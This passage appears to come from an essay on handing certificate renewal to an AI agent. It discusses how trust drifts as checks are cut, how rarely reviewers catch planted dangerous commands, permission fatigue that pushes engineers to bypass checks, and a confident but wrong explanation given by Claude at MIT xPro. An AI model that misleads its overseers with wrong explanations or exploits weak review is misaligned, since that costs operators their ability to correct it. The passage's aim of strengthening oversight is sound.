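| 6 months | 5,850 | 1,920 | 6 | 18 |
| 12 months | 11,700 | 1,950 | 3 | 18 |

After a year without trouble, the engineer may believe that the agent does harm at most three times a year, but the checks can't rule out as many as 18. Almost everything the engineer knows about the agent comes from the first three months, perhaps from an older version of the model. The engineer never decided to trust the agent this much, but made a series of monthly cuts in checking, each reasonable given the month before.

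The gap matters less where harm is detected quickly. If the agent installs a bad certificate, the outside check should fail within minutes, so a month without alerts is evidence that installations are going well. But if the agent edits a DNS record in a way that blocks a renewal two months later, the edit causes no alert that month.

Automation can also hide its own failures. Bainbridge warns that a controller may compensate for a fault until the problem is beyond control, and argues that automatic systems should "fail obviously". Certainly's test sites instead failed quietly by reusing their old certificates.

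Meanwhile, people who renewed certificates by hand leave, and some managers don't replace them. In the interview that Stevens reported, Ramakrishnan said that his customers' platform teams have stayed the same size or shrunk while their infrastructure grew. One customer had a 900-person chat channel just for sorting incidents. Ramakrishnan sells an agent as the solution. The teams probably do need help, but a smaller team will also have fewer people who can take over from the agent.

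Staff may eventually repeat that the work is automated without knowing whether it is. Another reader of Surfing Complexity asked two technicians at one firm whether they knew their certificate was about to expire. Both said everything was automated, but the certificate then expired. The reader was advertising a monitoring app, but many of the outages described earlier followed the same pattern.

A serious failure can then send the team back to resistance. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who have seen automation make a mistake may reject it even if it is still better than the alternative. By then, manual work is worse than it was at the start because the team is out of practice.

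### Fewer but weightier approvals

Asking for fewer approvals is the remedy with the strongest evidence, although most of that evidence comes from one vendor. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more approval prompts. Claude Code users rejected 3 per cent of requests to take a single action, but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

People read plans more closely, but that doesn't prove they would notice a dangerous one. A user might reject a plan because it is too long or they prefer another approach. To find out, someone would have to plant harmful plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

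The earlier rule for approvals was based on reviewers catching 80 per cent of wrong changes, which made a review of a load-balancer change worth $400 on average. At the 13.6 per cent that the testers managed, the same review is worth $68. At 5 per cent it is worth $25, which may not pay for the engineer's time. Reviews are worth having only if the operator makes them rare and clear enough for people to do them properly.

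Too many prompts can also lead people to avoid the checks. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted Claude Code's auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks. In this mode, Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. An operator managing certificates could similarly call in a person once the policy check has refused the agent several times.

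### Practice and planned failures

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that isn't possible, they need simulators. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, and an expensive, realistic one is needed only for practising fast, exact reactions. Replacing a certificate doesn't require such reactions, so a test domain and a spare server should be enough for practice.

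The administrators whom Barrett and colleagues observed might spend a week preparing for a handful of commands. They rehearsed on several test systems in turn, which checked the commands and gave them experience of solving problems. This is good evidence that professionals consider practice worth the time, but neither Bainbridge nor Barrett and colleagues measured whether it shortens a later outage. The case for practice rests on an argument about memory and skill, and on outages in which people had to learn the procedure while users waited.

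Operators need more than practice at known tasks, because the agent leaves them the unfamiliar ones. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault and that written procedures can't cover everything. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then expect them to supply intelligence. A trainer can instead plant a fault that the trainees don't know about, so that they practise working out the cause.

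Bainbridge thought that making the automation itself fail more often to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. Staff should therefore know that planned-failure exercises take place, but not when, and learn immediately afterwards that a fault was planted. The agent's record should also exclude the exercise results.

The table gives an example for a team of six engineers. The frequencies are invented.

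| Exercise | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Renew and install a certificate by hand on a test server, using only the emergency instructions | Each engineer, twice a year | Missing permissions and outdated steps |
| Find the cause of a planted fault without the agent's help | Two engineers, every quarter | Whether anyone can still diagnose an unfamiliar failure |
| Take over from a halted agent partway through a repair | Each engineer, once a year | Whether the handover record is enough |
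| Review a harmful proposal that the software won't carry out | Once a month, at random | The share of bad changes that reviewers catch |

The manual renewals take an hour or two each, or 12 to 24 hours a year for the team. The engineer should do them with their normal credentials, because practicing with special access would hide a missing permission that could stall a real repair.

The monthly proposals measure the most useful number, the rate at which reviewers catch them, but they do so slowly. If reviewers catch nine of 12 in a year, the best estimate is 75 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. That is still enough to distinguish a team whose reviews work from one that performs like Anthropic's testers.

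### Visible reasons and clear accountability

Haber and Bailey watched an administrator lose several hours to an error message that read "Cannot reach server: Error 1231A" because he was looking at the wrong one of three servers. A message with the server's name and port number would have let him find the cause very quickly. They recommend that tools record who started each operation, why, and which settings changed, because troubleshooters soon need that history. They didn't test how much time this saves.

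A clear and confident explanation that turns out to be wrong, like Claude's at MIT xPro, can lead engineers to trust an agent too much. It is safer for the agent to start with evidence that an engineer can confirm in a minute, such as the two end dates or the DNS record that doesn't match.

Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. If an engineer has to repeat the whole diagnosis before approving a change, the agent has only added work. Bainbridge also argues that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it has to work at their pace and by methods they understand, even if that is less efficient. An agent that installs certificates one server at a time, in a fixed order, meets that standard better than one that uses a different procedure each time.

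Accountability has the least evidence behind it. The field studies show that administrators fear blame for failures, but the studies don't compare teams that assign blame differently. It is reasonable to infer that people should answer for what they control. Whoever grants an agent write authority should answer for the limits on that authority, and the engineer on duty should answer for responding to pages. A reviewer should answer for an approval only if the proposal included the facts they needed and they had time to read it.

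Without such a division, the engineer on duty gets blamed for an agent that someone else chose and configured. A cautious engineer will refuse to use it, and a tired one will approve whatever it proposes, since a record of the approval at least shows that they followed the procedure. The manager who decided to introduce the agent can also pay for the exercises. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may need the most training, so a manager who budgets for the hours an agent saves should set some of them aside for practice.
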